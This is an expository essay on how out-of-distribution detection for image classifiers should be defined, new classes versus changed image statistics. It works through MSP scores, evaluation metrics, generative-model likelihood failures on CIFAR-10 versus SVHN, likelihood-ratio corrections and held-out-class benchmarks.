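# Should out-of-distribution detection be defined by new classes or by changed image statistics?

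## Two definitions of out-of-distribution

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of flagging inputs that differ from the data used to train a machine-learning model. The model is typically an image classifier, a neural network that assigns every picture to one of a fixed list of classes, even if none of them fits. A classifier trained on photographs of dogs and cars will label a photograph of a bicycle "dog" or "car", quite possibly with high probability. A pencil sketch of a dog looks very different from the training photographs, but "dog" is still the right label. Most researchers want a detector to flag the bicycle, but they disagree about whether it should flag the sketch.

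The reasons for wanting a detector are practical. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, worried that classifiers fail without warning. A medical model, for example, can give a confident wrong diagnosis when the case should have gone to a doctor. Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, considered a tool that identifies species from naturalists' photographs and should refer new species to an expert. Safety engineers have a more formal reason. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, explain that engineers can vouch for an autonomous system only under stated operating conditions, so somebody has to notice when the system leaves them. Their examples include a traffic-sign detector for the European market that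 encounters a Chinese sign, and a vision model trained on daytime images that now runs at night. The Chinese sign is more or less a new class, while nightfall changes the pixels but not the classes, so the reasons for wanting a detector don't settle the definition either.

### A score and a threshold

A detector consists of a function $S(x)$ that scores each image $x$ and a threshold $\lambda$. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark suite for such detectors, uses the convention that a higher score means a stranger image, so the detector flags $x$ as OOD when $S(x) \geq \lambda$ and treats all other images as in-distribution (ID).

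The simplest score in common use comes from Hendrycks and Gimpel. The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, the logit $z_k$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The maximum softmax probability, or MSP, is the largest probability a classifier's softmax assigns to any class. A low MSP suggests that an input is out-of-distribution (OOD), so one can use $S = 1 - \text{MSP}$ as an OOD score. Suppose a classifier gives a dog photograph logits of 4.6 for "dog" and 0 for "car". The MSP is 0.99 and the score is 0.01. If a bicycle photograph gets logits of 1.2 and 1.0, its MSP is 0.55 and its score is 0.45. Any threshold between the two scores separates the photographs.

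The MSP is an unreliable estimate of the probability that a classifier is right. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the average MSP was 91%. They claimed only that familiar, correctly classified images tend to get a higher MSP than unfamiliar ones, which is enough for a detector because it needs only the ordering. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe the MSP as still highly competitive, though they think the whole approach is misconceived.

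The MSP is a post-hoc detector, meaning that it works on the outputs of an existing classifier. It therefore needs labelled training images, which is the supervised setting. In unsupervised OOD detection there are only the images. If the same dogs and cars were in a folder with no labels, nothing in the folder would determine whether it stood for "dogs and cars", "things one finds in a street" or just "photographs". *Data Invariants to Understand Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) treats this as the central difficulty, because without labels there is no context to separate semantic differences from irrelevant ones. It proposes looking for training invariants, which are functions of an image's features that stay constant or nearly constant over the whole training set, and flagging images that break them.

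### What the formulas allow

Write $p(x, y)$ for the joint distribution of images $x$ and their correct labels $y$. It splits into two factors:

$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$$

The first factor describes which images turn up, and how often. The second describes which label is correct for a given image.

Covariate shift means that $p(x)$ changes while $p(y \mid x)$ stays fixed. The pencil sketch is an example because sketches hardly ever appear among the training photographs but do appear at test time, while the correct label for a sketch of a dog is still "dog".

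Semantic shift means that the test images show classes absent from the training labels. If $\mathcal{Y}_{\text{ID}}$ is the set of training labels, here {dog, car}, then the OOD labels are all those outside it, and the two sets are disjoint:

$$\mathcal{Y}_{\text{OOD}} = \{\, y : y \notin \mathcal{Y}_{\text{ID}} \,\}, \qquad \mathcal{Y}_{\text{ID}} \cap \mathcal{Y}_{\text{OOD}} = \emptyset$$

The bicycle falls here.

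Papers define semantic shift less consistently than these formulas suggest. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, write it as a change in the label distribution, $P(Y) \neq P'(Y)$. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, write it as a change in $P(Y \mid X)$. The first inequality alone is too broad, because $P(Y)$ also changes when the data goes from nine dogs per car to equal numbers, even though no new class appears. Yang and colleagues exclude this case by adding, in words, that OOD samples must not share labels with the training data. *What Information Matters?* (2026), a paper on graph data, also allows a looser case in which the test labels include all the training labels plus some new ones.

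Hendrycks and Gimpel posed the problem as predicting whether a test example comes "from a different distribution from the training data", the phrase that introduces the subject almost everywhere. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, made this precise with two distinct distributions on the space of images, $P_X$ for training and $Q_X$ for the rest, without mentioning labels. If the training data are photographs of dogs and cars, then bicycle photographs and pencil sketches of dogs both have a different $p(x)$, so both are out-of-distribution under this definition.

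Tamang and colleagues call test data OOD whenever the joint distribution $p(x, y)$ differs from the training one. A change in either factor is enough, so including labels in the definition doesn't by itself separate new classes from changed image statistics. They accept this and treat covariate and semantic shift as two kinds of OOD.

Zhang and colleagues offer a more careful definition, but it has the same problem. They found no formal definition of OOD data in earlier work and supplied one. Roughly, a distribution is OOD if almost all of its probability lies in a region of images and labels where the training distribution has practically none. Their example is a car image set against a dataset of animals. But a collection of photographs also gives practically no probability to a pencil sketch labeled "dog", so on a literal reading the sketches are OOD too. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless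 hold that images with covariate shift stay in-distribution as long as their labels are on the training list, and give a blurry dog as the example. The training data might already give some probability to a mild change like blur, but it gives practically none to pencil sketches, so they stay in-distribution only because of the label rule.

The phrase "drawn from a different distribution" can't settle the dispute, because it describes both new classes and changed image statistics. In *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal reject difference in distribution as a definition, largely for this reason, and instead separate four kinds of OOD data.

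### Measuring a detector, and why the definition changes the result

The usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots true positives against false positives at every threshold. The AUROC equals the probability that a random OOD image gets a more anomalous score than a random ID image. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

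In an invented example, three ordinary photographs from the training classes score 0.01, 0.05 and 0.30 (the last is a dog half hidden behind a car door). Two bicycles score 0.15 and 0.45, and a pencil sketch of a dog scores 0.40. If the bicycles and the sketch all count as OOD, there are nine ID–OOD pairs. The sketch and the bicycle at 0.45 score higher than all three ordinary photographs, and the bicycle at 0.15 scores higher than all but the half-hidden dog. The OOD image therefore scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.89.

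Under the semantic definition, the sketch moves to the ID side because its label is "dog". That leaves eight pairs, with each of the two bicycles compared against each of the four ID images. The bicycle at 0.45 scores higher than all four ID images, and the one at 0.15 scores higher than two and lower than two. The AUROC is therefore 6/8, or 0.75, with the same detector. Leaving the sketch out of the test raises the AUROC to 5/6, or 0.83.

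Average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve, is the other common measure. To compute it, we sort the images from most to least anomalous, record the precision at each OOD image, and average those values. Precision is the share of images up to that point that are OOD. With all three odd images counted as OOD, the ranking begins bicycle, sketch, half-hidden dog, bicycle, and the precisions are 1, 1 and 3/4, for an average of 0.92. Chance level varies with the test set because it equals the share of images that are OOD, which is 0.5 for three in six.

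Average precision falls as OOD images become rarer, while the AUROC does not change. If we replace each ordinary photograph with a hundred copies that have the same score, the AUROC is still 0.89, but average precision drops to 0.68 because a hundred half-hidden dogs now rank ahead of the last bicycle. Chance level for average precision is then about 0.01. Ahmed and Courville stopped using the AUROC because the anomalies they cared about were few, and a detector that raises many false alarms for each one is not much use.

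### How "a different dataset" became the test

Any such test needs OOD images, and one source Hendrycks and Gimpel suggested was a different dataset. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, dog and truck, and took OOD images from SUN, a collection of 397 kinds of scene. The MSP reached an AUROC of 0.95.

Their paper is broader than the practice that grew out of it. In one experiment, they tested semantic shift by training a text classifier on 15 newsgroup topics and holding out 5 others, and got an AUROC of 0.75 on the held-out topics. In another, they added airport noise to recorded speech that stayed perfectly audible to people, and the AUROC was 0.99. This is covariate shift, because the sounds to be recognised hadn't changed. Comparing the two AUROCs doesn't mean much because the systems are too different. The paper called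 both experiments out-of-distribution detection.

For images, switching datasets caught on, perhaps because it is so easy, since any existing labelled dataset will do. Liang and colleagues used the same set-up a year later, testing CIFAR images against scenes, other objects and synthetic noise. In one of these tests, they set the threshold so that 95% of CIFAR-10 images passed as ID. With the plain MSP, 34.7% of the OOD images passed too. Their modified softmax score cut this to 4.3%. By 2019, treating other datasets as OOD was the prevalent trend, according to Ahmed and Courville, who objected to it. A second dataset usually has new classes, but its images also come from different cameras and are cropped and selected differently. A high AUROC doesn't show which of these differences the detector picked up.

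Surveys then specified which kind of shift OOD detection should detect. Yang and colleagues put anomaly detection, novelty detection, open-set recognition, OOD detection and outlier detection into one scheme. They distinguished the problems by whether the shift is covariate or semantic, whether the training data hold one class or several, whether the system must also classify the ID images, and whether all the data are available from the start. In this scheme, OOD detection means detecting semantic shift when the training data hold several classes and the system must also classify the ID images. They wrote that, for most tasks, "distribution" should mean the label distribution.

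Yang and colleagues call the detection of covariate shift controversial because another branch of research tries to make classifiers work on the shifted images. They allow exceptions for medical imaging and for game-playing systems that their designers never meant to transfer, where a model may do better to refuse anything that departs from its training conditions. To cover these cases, they offer a second definition, which counts a sample as OOD if the model "cannot or does not want to generalize" to it. This definition is sensible, but it leaves whoever deploys the classifier to decide whether the pencil sketch is OOD.

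Most later work follows the main definition. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) adopts it, and *COOkeD* (2025) counts every input without semantic shift as in-distribution. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) still counts both semantic and covariate shift as OOD.

The test sets changed less than the stated aim did. Open-set recognition, which Yang and colleagues regard as the same problem as OOD detection, splits a single dataset by class. OOD detection kept pairing whole datasets, now requiring that their labels not overlap. As a partial remedy, benchmark designers divide the OOD sets into near-OOD, which closely resemble the training data, and far-OOD, which hardly resemble it. In the first version of the *OpenOOD* benchmark (2022), near-OOD sets have only semantic shift, and far-OOD sets add an obvious covariate shift. For CIFAR-10, the near sets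 are other photographs of objects, and the far sets include digits and textures.

The distinction has since become less clear. Zhang and colleagues grouped the sets for ImageNet, a much larger photo collection, by how hard they were for detectors. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç et al., 2026) describes near-OOD images as "semantically or visually closer" to the training classes, which could mean either kind of closeness. *RankOOD* (2025) lists an AUROC of 0.88 for the plain MSP on the near-OOD sets for CIFAR-10, which means that MSP puts about one pair in eight in the wrong order. Its AUROC is 0.80 for CIFAR-100, a version with a hundred classes.

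Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag new classes, changed image properties such as brightness and texture, or broken training invariants. One version of the new-class view considers only the Semantic Difference Space, the directions in input space along which the training classes differ. The cases below are ones where these views disagree, and some also compare them with a rival goal, failure detection. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* defends that goal and argues that a monitor should be judged by whether it discards wrong predictions.

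## CIFAR-10 against house numbers and scenes: datasets that pixel statistics tell apart

Many out-of-distribution (OOD) tests use SVHN (Street View House Numbers), a dataset of photographed digits. If a model was trained on CIFAR-10, which has small photographs of ten classes such as airplanes, dogs and trucks, all the definitions count SVHN as OOD. Digits aren't among the training classes, the pixels have different statistics, and the images lack whatever the training images had in common. People dispute which of these facts makes SVHN OOD. The answer matters because a detector can get SVHN right from pixel statistics alone and still miss a new kind of animal.

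### The argument for a statistical definition

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers in total, so a distribution over images is a distribution over pixel values. If the values at test time follow a different distribution, the images are literally out-of-distribution, and this definition requires no labels. A detector can fit a density model $p(x)$ to the training images and flag any image with a low density. A classifier has seen few examples in low-density regions, so its answers there probably deserve less trust.

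Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* that covariate shift can badly degrade a model's predictions and, in some specialised imaging, can be a sign of system failure. A faulty sensor, for example, adds noise to pictures of familiar objects, and a detector built only for new classes will let those pictures through. Viviers and colleagues also object to defining the problem by what a particular classifier gets wrong, because every classifier would then have its own rules for rejecting data, even on the same dataset. That seems a fair complaint about any definition that depends on what a model "cannot or does not want to generalize" to.

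### Three Gaussians against the benchmarks

Ahmed and Courville, who think OOD tests should use new classes in a stated context, built a very crude statistical detector. They fitted a mixture of three Gaussians (bell curves) to the pixel values of CIFAR-10, one colour channel at a time, and scored each test image by its likelihood under that mixture. The mixture describes only pixel values, so it cannot represent a wing or a wheel. They ran the detector on the standard test sets, which included LSUN and iSUN (collections of scenes) and TinyImageNet (a smaller version of ImageNet).

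| OOD images | Average precision |
|---|---|
| LSUN, resized | 99.77% |
| iSUN | 99.21% |
| TinyImageNet, resized | 99.03% |
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 96.84% |
| LSUN, cropped | 58.06% |
| One held-out CIFAR-10 class (average of ten runs) | 11.17% |

The mixture compared very well with the published detectors of the time on every dataset except the LSUN crops. In the held-out-class runs, one class in ten is OOD, so chance is about 10%, and the mixture did hardly better than that. Ahmed and Courville don't give the share of OOD images for the other rows. If the datasets were of equal size, chance would be 50%, and the mixture's result on the LSUN crops would also be close to chance.

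Most of those crops are patches of nearly uniform colour and texture, with pixel values well inside CIFAR-10's range, so the mixture gives them a fairly high likelihood. Thresholding another trivial feature, the amount of edge in the image, does much better, with an average precision of around 87.5%. Ahmed and Courville chose that feature after looking at the crops, so the result shows how easy the images are to separate, but not that anyone would have thought of edges in advance.

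Another problem with the TinyImageNet rows is that, as Ahmed and Courville note, the dataset contains dogs, cats, frogs and birds, which are all CIFAR-10 classes. Under the semantic definition, part of that 99.03% is therefore credit for mistakes, such as flagging dogs as out-of-distribution.

So a high score on a second dataset is no evidence that a detector has picked up anything about objects.

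The 11.17% is less damaging to the statistical definition than it looks. If OOD means "has unusual pixel values", a held-out class of CIFAR-10 photographs is in-distribution, and the mixture is right to accept it. A defender could also ask for richer statistics than single pixel values. But if every statistic counts, meaning the whole of $p(x)$, the held-out class is OOD because no training image shows it. The statistical definition therefore differs from the new-class definition only once someone specifies which statistics count, and pixel values don't determine which ones should.

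### Why house numbers come out as more likely

In 2018 most people expected that a better density model would fix all this. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tried Glow, a flow model. A flow model maps each image reversibly to a vector of latent numbers with a simple known distribution, usually a Gaussian, which makes the density of any image exactly computable. They reported it in bits per dimension, where $D$ is the number of pixel values and lower means more likely:

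$$\text{bpd}(x) = -\frac{1}{D}\log_2 p(x)$$

After training on CIFAR-10, Glow averaged 3.464 bits per dimension on unseen CIFAR-10 images and 2.389 on SVHN house numbers, where fewer bits mean higher likelihood. Over 3,072 dimensions, the gap of 1.075 bits comes to about 3,300 bits, so on average (in log terms) the model gave a house number about $2^{3300}$ times the density of an unseen CIFAR-10 image. The whole SVHN histogram was shifted toward higher likelihood, so a few outliers don't explain the gap. Two other families of generative model, PixelCNNs and variational autoencoders, behaved the same way, and averaging five separately trained Glows didn't help. But a Glow trained on SVHN does not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images than to SVHN images.

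*Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks through Hierarchies of Distributions and Features* (Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues, 2020) reports an AUROC of 0.088 for Glow's raw likelihood on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, far below the 0.5 expected from chance. If one image is drawn from each dataset, the house number gets the higher likelihood more than nine times out of ten. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC to 0.912, but the detector would then fail on random noise. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) found that the same kind of model separates noise from CIFAR-10 perfectly when the score is not reversed.

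The explanation from Nalisnick and colleagues starts with the formula for a flow $f$ with latent density $p_z$:

$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

The second term measures how much the map stretches space around $x$. In ordinary Glow, this term pushed SVHN's likelihood above CIFAR-10's. But SVHN still had the higher likelihood in a version of Glow where the term is the same for every image and so can't affect the ranking.

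For that version they could work out why. Let $p^*$ be the CIFAR-10 distribution and $q$ the SVHN distribution, and suppose that both have the same mean image $x_0$, which is roughly true. Expand $\log p(x)$ to second order around $x_0$ and average it over each dataset. The constant terms cancel, the first-order terms cancel because the means agree, and what remains is

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{Tr}\{H(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*})\}$$

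Here $H$ holds the second derivatives of the log density at $x_0$, and $\Sigma_q$ and $\Sigma_{p^*}$ are the covariances of the two datasets. With a Gaussian latent density, the curvature is negative, so moving away from the mean costs likelihood. SVHN also varies less than CIFAR-10. Summed over pixel positions, its variances in the three colour channels are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6, against 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1. A negative curvature times a negative difference in variance is positive:

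$$\frac{1}{2\sigma_\psi^2}\left[12.3\,\alpha_1^2 + 6.5\,\alpha_2^2 + 14.5\,\alpha_3^2\right] \geq 0$$

The $\alpha$'s depend on the trained weights, and $\sigma_\psi^2$ is the latent variance. Because squares can't be negative, further training can't reverse the order.

Even a perfect model can assign higher average log density to a different dataset than to its training data, and a one-dimensional example shows this without a neural network. If the training data come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model is exactly that Gaussian, the average log density of the training data is −1.42. A second dataset with mean 0 and variance 0.25 has a higher average, −1.04, because its points are bunched around the peak. Nalisnick and colleagues describe SVHN similarly, writing that it "sits inside of" CIFAR-10.

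According to the theory, pulling an image's pixel values towards mid-grey should raise its likelihood, because it reduces the variance. This held in tests on both datasets. However, the derivation is a rough local approximation, and it covers only the constant-stretch version of Glow.

### What the likelihood mostly measures

Serrà and colleagues gave a more general account, in which the likelihood mostly tracks how simple an image is. When they averaged random noise over larger and larger blocks, until each image was a single flat colour, the likelihood under a CIFAR-10 model rose steadily. Across a dozen datasets, the correlation between an image's likelihood and its size after lossless compression was below −0.9, so file size could almost replace the generative model.

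Schirrmeister and colleagues traced the effect to local smoothness. They compared each pixel with the mean of its 3-by-3 neighbourhood, made a histogram of the differences, and scored images from that histogram alone. For CIFAR-10 and SVHN images, this score had a rank correlation above 0.83 with Glow's likelihood. Likelihoods from Glows trained separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and a large general collection had rank correlations above 0.96 with one another, which suggests that the training set barely affects the ranking.

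They also spliced pairs of images together, combining the amplitudes of one image's Fourier transform with the phases of the other's. The result looks like the image that supplied the phases, but its likelihood correlated at above 0.8 with the likelihoods of images that shared its amplitudes and at below 0.05 with those of images that shared its phases.

A better density model does not make a better detector either. When Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced Glow's convolutions with fully connected layers and trained on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), the fit worsened from 2.9 to 4.8 bits per dimension, but the AUROC against handwritten digits rose from 0.15 to 0.81.

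### Three ways to correct the likelihood

Three corrections followed within two years, and all of them compare the model with a second, less specific one.

Serrà and colleagues subtract the compressed size of the image. With $L(x)$ as that size in bits per dimension and the model's likelihood in the same units, the score is

$$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x)$$

Suppose a house number takes 2.4 bits to encode under the model and 2.6 under the compressor, while a CIFAR-10 photograph takes 3.5 and 4.3 (the compressor figures are invented). Subtracting the compressor's figure from the model's gives scores of −0.2 and −0.8, so the house number now correctly scores as more unusual. The model has learned something specific to CIFAR-10 photographs that a general compressor lacks, and this doesn't help it with house numbers. A compressor amounts to a probability model with $p_0(x) = 2^{-L(x)}$, so $S$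 is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio.

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, assume that an image consists of a background part $x_B$ and an independent semantic part $x_S$, so that $p(x) = p(x_B)\,p(x_S)$. They train one model on the normal images and a second on damaged copies, in which a random share of the pixel values, typically 10–20%, has been swapped for other values. The damage wrecks the objects but leaves the general background statistics. If both models capture the background equally well, it cancels in the ratio:

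$$\log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\theta_0}(x)} \approx \log p_\theta(x_S) - \log p_{\theta_0}(x_S)$$

Ren and colleagues define OOD by class, although their detector uses no class labels. To choose how much to corrupt the images in the CIFAR-10 experiment, they used greyscale CIFAR-10 images as OOD examples. Converting an image to greyscale changes its pixel statistics but not its class, so they tuned a detector meant for new classes on covariate shift alone.

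Schirrmeister and colleagues train a second model, $p_{\text{g}}$, on 80 Million Tiny Images, a huge general collection, and score each image by $\log p_{\text{in}}(x) - \log p_{\text{g}}(x)$, where a low value suggests OOD. The subtraction largely cancels the effect of smoothness and other properties common to all photographs. They also tried a simpler score that keeps only the part of the likelihood from Glow's last and coarsest stage, where the features relate more to whole objects.

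All the AUROCs below are for models trained on CIFAR-10. Ren and colleagues used PixelCNN++, which predicts each pixel from the earlier ones, and the other rows are for Glow.

| Correction | SVHN, raw | SVHN, corrected | CIFAR-100, raw | CIFAR-100, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed size, as first published | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.582 | 0.736 |
| Compressed size, re-run by Schirrmeister and colleagues | 0.088 | 0.754 | 0.517 | 0.573 |
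| Model of damaged copies | 0.095 | 0.931 | – | – |
| Model of general images | 0.088 | 0.939 | 0.517 | 0.668 |
| Last stage of Glow only | 0.088 | 0.929 | 0.517 | 0.600 |

The jump usually quoted for the complexity correction is from 0.088 to 0.950. *Data Invariants to Understand Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* credits both figures to Schirrmeister and colleagues. However, the 0.950 matches the table that Serrà and colleagues published, and Schirrmeister and colleagues say those results can't be compared with anyone else's, because the in-distribution scores came from images the model had trained on. That seems to have mattered, since in Serrà and colleagues' own table the corrected Glow score tells unseen CIFAR-10 photographs from the training ones with an AUROC of 0.618, when it should be about 0.5. The re-run reached only 0.754, but it used the PNG compressor where the original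 used a stronger one, FLIF, so the choice of images may not account for the whole gap. For the method in its simplest form, 0.754 is probably the safer figure.

The corrections clearly improved detection of SVHN. They help much less with CIFAR-100, where the classes are new but the photographs look much like CIFAR-10's. They also help little when the training set is a single CIFAR class, or a group of related classes, and the rest are OOD. In that setting, *Data Invariants* reports 0.538 for Glow and 0.557 with the complexity correction. Schirrmeister and colleagues reached 0.845 on CIFAR-100, but only by also using the general collection during training as examples of what to reject. Their detector therefore depends on which outliers someone selected as well as on the statistics of the training set.

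Later generative models had the same problem. *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know* (2021) raises AUROC on SVHN from 0.083 with the raw likelihood to 0.811 with its own likelihood ratio. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) finds that input complexity also strongly affects the likelihoods of diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Its remedy is again a ratio corrected for complexity.

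### Is low density the right idea at all?

One could blame all this on imperfect models. Le Lan and Dinh, in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (2020), argue that the trouble goes deeper, because a density depends on the coordinates in which we write the data down. If $y = g(x)$ is a reversible relabelling of $x$, then

$$p_Y(y) = p_X(x)\left|\frac{dx}{dy}\right|$$

In an invented case, each image is a single brightness $b$ between 0 and 1, with density $2b$. A dark image at 0.1 has density 0.2 and a bright one at 0.9 has density 1.8, so the dark image looks anomalous. If we record $b^2$ instead of $b$, the density becomes 1 everywhere, and neither image looks anomalous. If we record $b^4$, the density becomes $1/(2b^2)$, which is 50 for the dark image and about 0.62 for the bright one, so now the bright image looks anomalous. The images and how often they occur stay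 the same, and only the scale changes. Cameras and file formats do differ in how they convert light into numbers.

One reply is that stored pixel values are whole numbers, so each possible image has an actual probability, which relabelling doesn't change.

That doesn't make low probability a sound test, though, because the most probable single images can still be unrepresentative. Among the inputs that Nalisnick and colleagues tried on their CIFAR-10 Glow model, images of one constant colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension, although they aren't typical CIFAR-10 photographs.

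The ratio corrections work better here, because a change of coordinates multiplies both models' densities for an image by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. But somebody has to choose the second model, and that choice determines which differences count. A compressor, a model of damaged copies and a model of general photographs each cancel something different.

Another fix drops the assumption that normal images have high density. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposes checking whether an input belongs to the model's typical set, where nearly all of its samples fall. In a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, the density peaks at the centre, but almost every sample lies about 55 units from it. An input can therefore be suspicious because its likelihood is too high. The test distinguished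 several of the difficult dataset pairs. According to Serrà and colleagues, though, it works only on batches of inputs of the same type, which is a problem when a single image has to be checked.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, reject this repair and attribute the failure to the models instead. They prove that no detector can guarantee better than chance without assumptions about which OOD distributions matter, because for any score, the OOD images could all come from the region where that score most strongly indicates in-distribution data. They also argue that the true distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs probably gives house numbers little or no probability, so a correct model would flag them, and that small errors in estimating the density are enough to cause the failure.

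On SVHN this seems right. The one-dimensional example above applies only if the narrow dataset lies where training data also occur, and CIFAR-10 contains ten kinds of object, none of them a digit. So the SVHN result doesn't refute the statistical definition. But this defence relies on the true $p(x)$, and house numbers are missing from that distribution because of how people chose the classes. The statistical definition's answer here therefore depends on a semantic choice.

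### Splitting the image by frequency

Viviers and colleagues try to say in advance which statistics belong to which kind of shift. A low-pass filter blurs an image $x$ into its low-frequency part $x_L$, and subtracting that from the original leaves the high-frequency part $x_H$, the fine detail and noise. With hats for the test data, semantic shift means that the blurred images change while the detail that goes with a given blurred image stays about the same:

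$$P_{X_L} \neq P_{\hat{X}_L}, \qquad P_{X_H \mid X_L} \approx P_{\hat{X}_H \mid \hat{X}_L}$$

Covariate shift within a domain is the reverse:

$$P_{X_L} \approx P_{\hat{X}_L}, \qquad P_{X_H \mid X_L} \neq P_{\hat{X}_H \mid \hat{X}_L}$$

Their detector, CovariateFlow, is a flow model of $p(x_H \mid x_L)$ with fewer than a million parameters. It combines likelihood with a typicality score. They report that it accurately detects artificially corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and of a 200-class ImageNet subset. The design is attractive for detecting faulty sensors because a new object in front of a working camera needn't trigger it.

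As a general definition, it has trouble with ordinary cases. House numbers probably differ from CIFAR-10 in both parts, so they satisfy neither pair of conditions. Darkening every photograph changes the blurred images, which points to semantic shift, but Viviers and colleagues list lighting among the covariate changes. Two species that differ only in the fine pattern of their fur would count as a covariate shift, even though a naturalist would want the new species detected.

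## One CIFAR-10 class held out: the case for semantic boundaries

Suppose we remove every car from CIFAR-10's training photographs, train a classifier on the other nine classes, and test it on all ten. The cars come from the same collection as the other images, so they have much the same resolution, cropping and colours, and differ mainly in the kind of object shown. Ahmed and Courville recommend this as the default OOD test for object recognition, based on an argument about what a detector is for. Their three-Gaussian pixel model, which was good at detecting scenes, scored close to chance on this test.

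### What a detector is for

Ahmed and Courville conclude that OOD detection is worth doing only when the change is semantic. If a new phone compresses its photographs more heavily, a dog in them is still a dog, and the classifier should keep labelling it as one. But if a photograph shows an object outside the classifier's list of classes, every available label is wrong, and someone should be told. An image has thousands of pixel values, but only a few factors matter for any given task. Most changes to an image are therefore irrelevant, and a detector that responds to all of them will mostly raise unwanted alarms.

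They then argue that context decides which factors are semantic. In their example, a bed in the middle of a kitchen is an anomaly for a scene classifier, which has to judge the arrangement of the room, but not for an object recogniser, which only has to identify the bed. They add that wanting the recogniser to be less sure about a bed in a kitchen amounts to asking for a biased model.

If that is right, whether this kitchen is out-of-distribution depends on the task. Researchers often present density models as if the task didn't matter, and Ahmed and Courville think this makes OOD detection too broad to mean anything. They also allow for anomalies between the known classes. For example, a classifier of lions and tigers should split its probability evenly between the two when given a liger. Such cases are hard to collect, so their tests use whole new classes.

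The weak point is the first step, which describes how people would like classifiers to behave, whereas actual classifiers often fail when the pixels change. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, consider a driving system that learned to recognise cars by day. They want one detector for unfamiliar objects, such as a bicycle, and another for nightfall, when the objects are familiar but the system will probably do worse. Ahmed and Courville could reply that failure at night is a fault in the classifier and should be fixed by building a better one. That seems right as a research goal, but it doesn't help cars already on the road.

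Their applications mostly involve new classes. Besides the naturalists' tool, they mention camera traps that could alert wardens to an invasive species, and museum backlogs of unsorted specimens that include new species. A diagnostic tool may encounter a disease it has no label for, and a microbiology lab may find a new strain of a pathogen. They also give a case they admit is contrived, in which a self-driving car encounters an unfamiliar vehicle that moves differently from familiar ones.

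In such applications nobody has examples of the anomaly beforehand, so a fair test can't involve tuning the detector on them. Ahmed and Courville point out that some published methods were tuned this way, with new settings for each OOD dataset.

### Ten classifiers, each missing a class

Ahmed and Courville held out each of the ten classes in turn, with three trials per class, and used MSP to score the test images. Random scores would give an average precision of about 10%.

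Wang and colleagues offer some evidence that this design holds low-level properties steady. They trained a network on four CIFAR-10 classes and recorded the strongest activation after each of its four blocks. In the early blocks, which respond largely to edges and texture, images of the other six classes produced activations much like those of test images from the four training classes. The activations began to differ only in later blocks, whereas those for images of house numbers differed from the first block.

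Some bias remains even within one dataset. Ahmed and Courville noticed that photographs of ringneck snakes usually show them in someone's hand, because the snakes are small, and that race cars are usually on race tracks. A detector could score well by responding to the hand or the track instead of the snake or the car. They therefore hold out every class in turn, because a method might do well on a single fixed split through one such coincidence.

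| Held-out class | Average precision with MSP | Accuracy on the other nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Deer | 49.11% | 95.87% |
| Bird | 46.55% | 95.90% |
| Airplane | 43.30% | 96.00% |
| Frog | 40.91% | 95.65% |
| Cat | 38.06% | 97.05% |
| Horse | 36.18% | 95.64% |
| Ship | 28.35% | 95.70% |
| Truck | 27.17% | 96.04% |
| Dog | 25.39% | 96.64% |
| Automobile | 14.13% | 95.78% |
| Mean | 34.92% | 96.03% |

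A mean of 34.92% is well above chance but still low. Roughly, of the images ranked at or above a typical image of the missing class, only about one in three belongs to that class. For automobiles, it is one in seven. The modified softmax score of Liang and colleagues raised the mean only to 36.63% and did slightly worse than MSP on automobiles.

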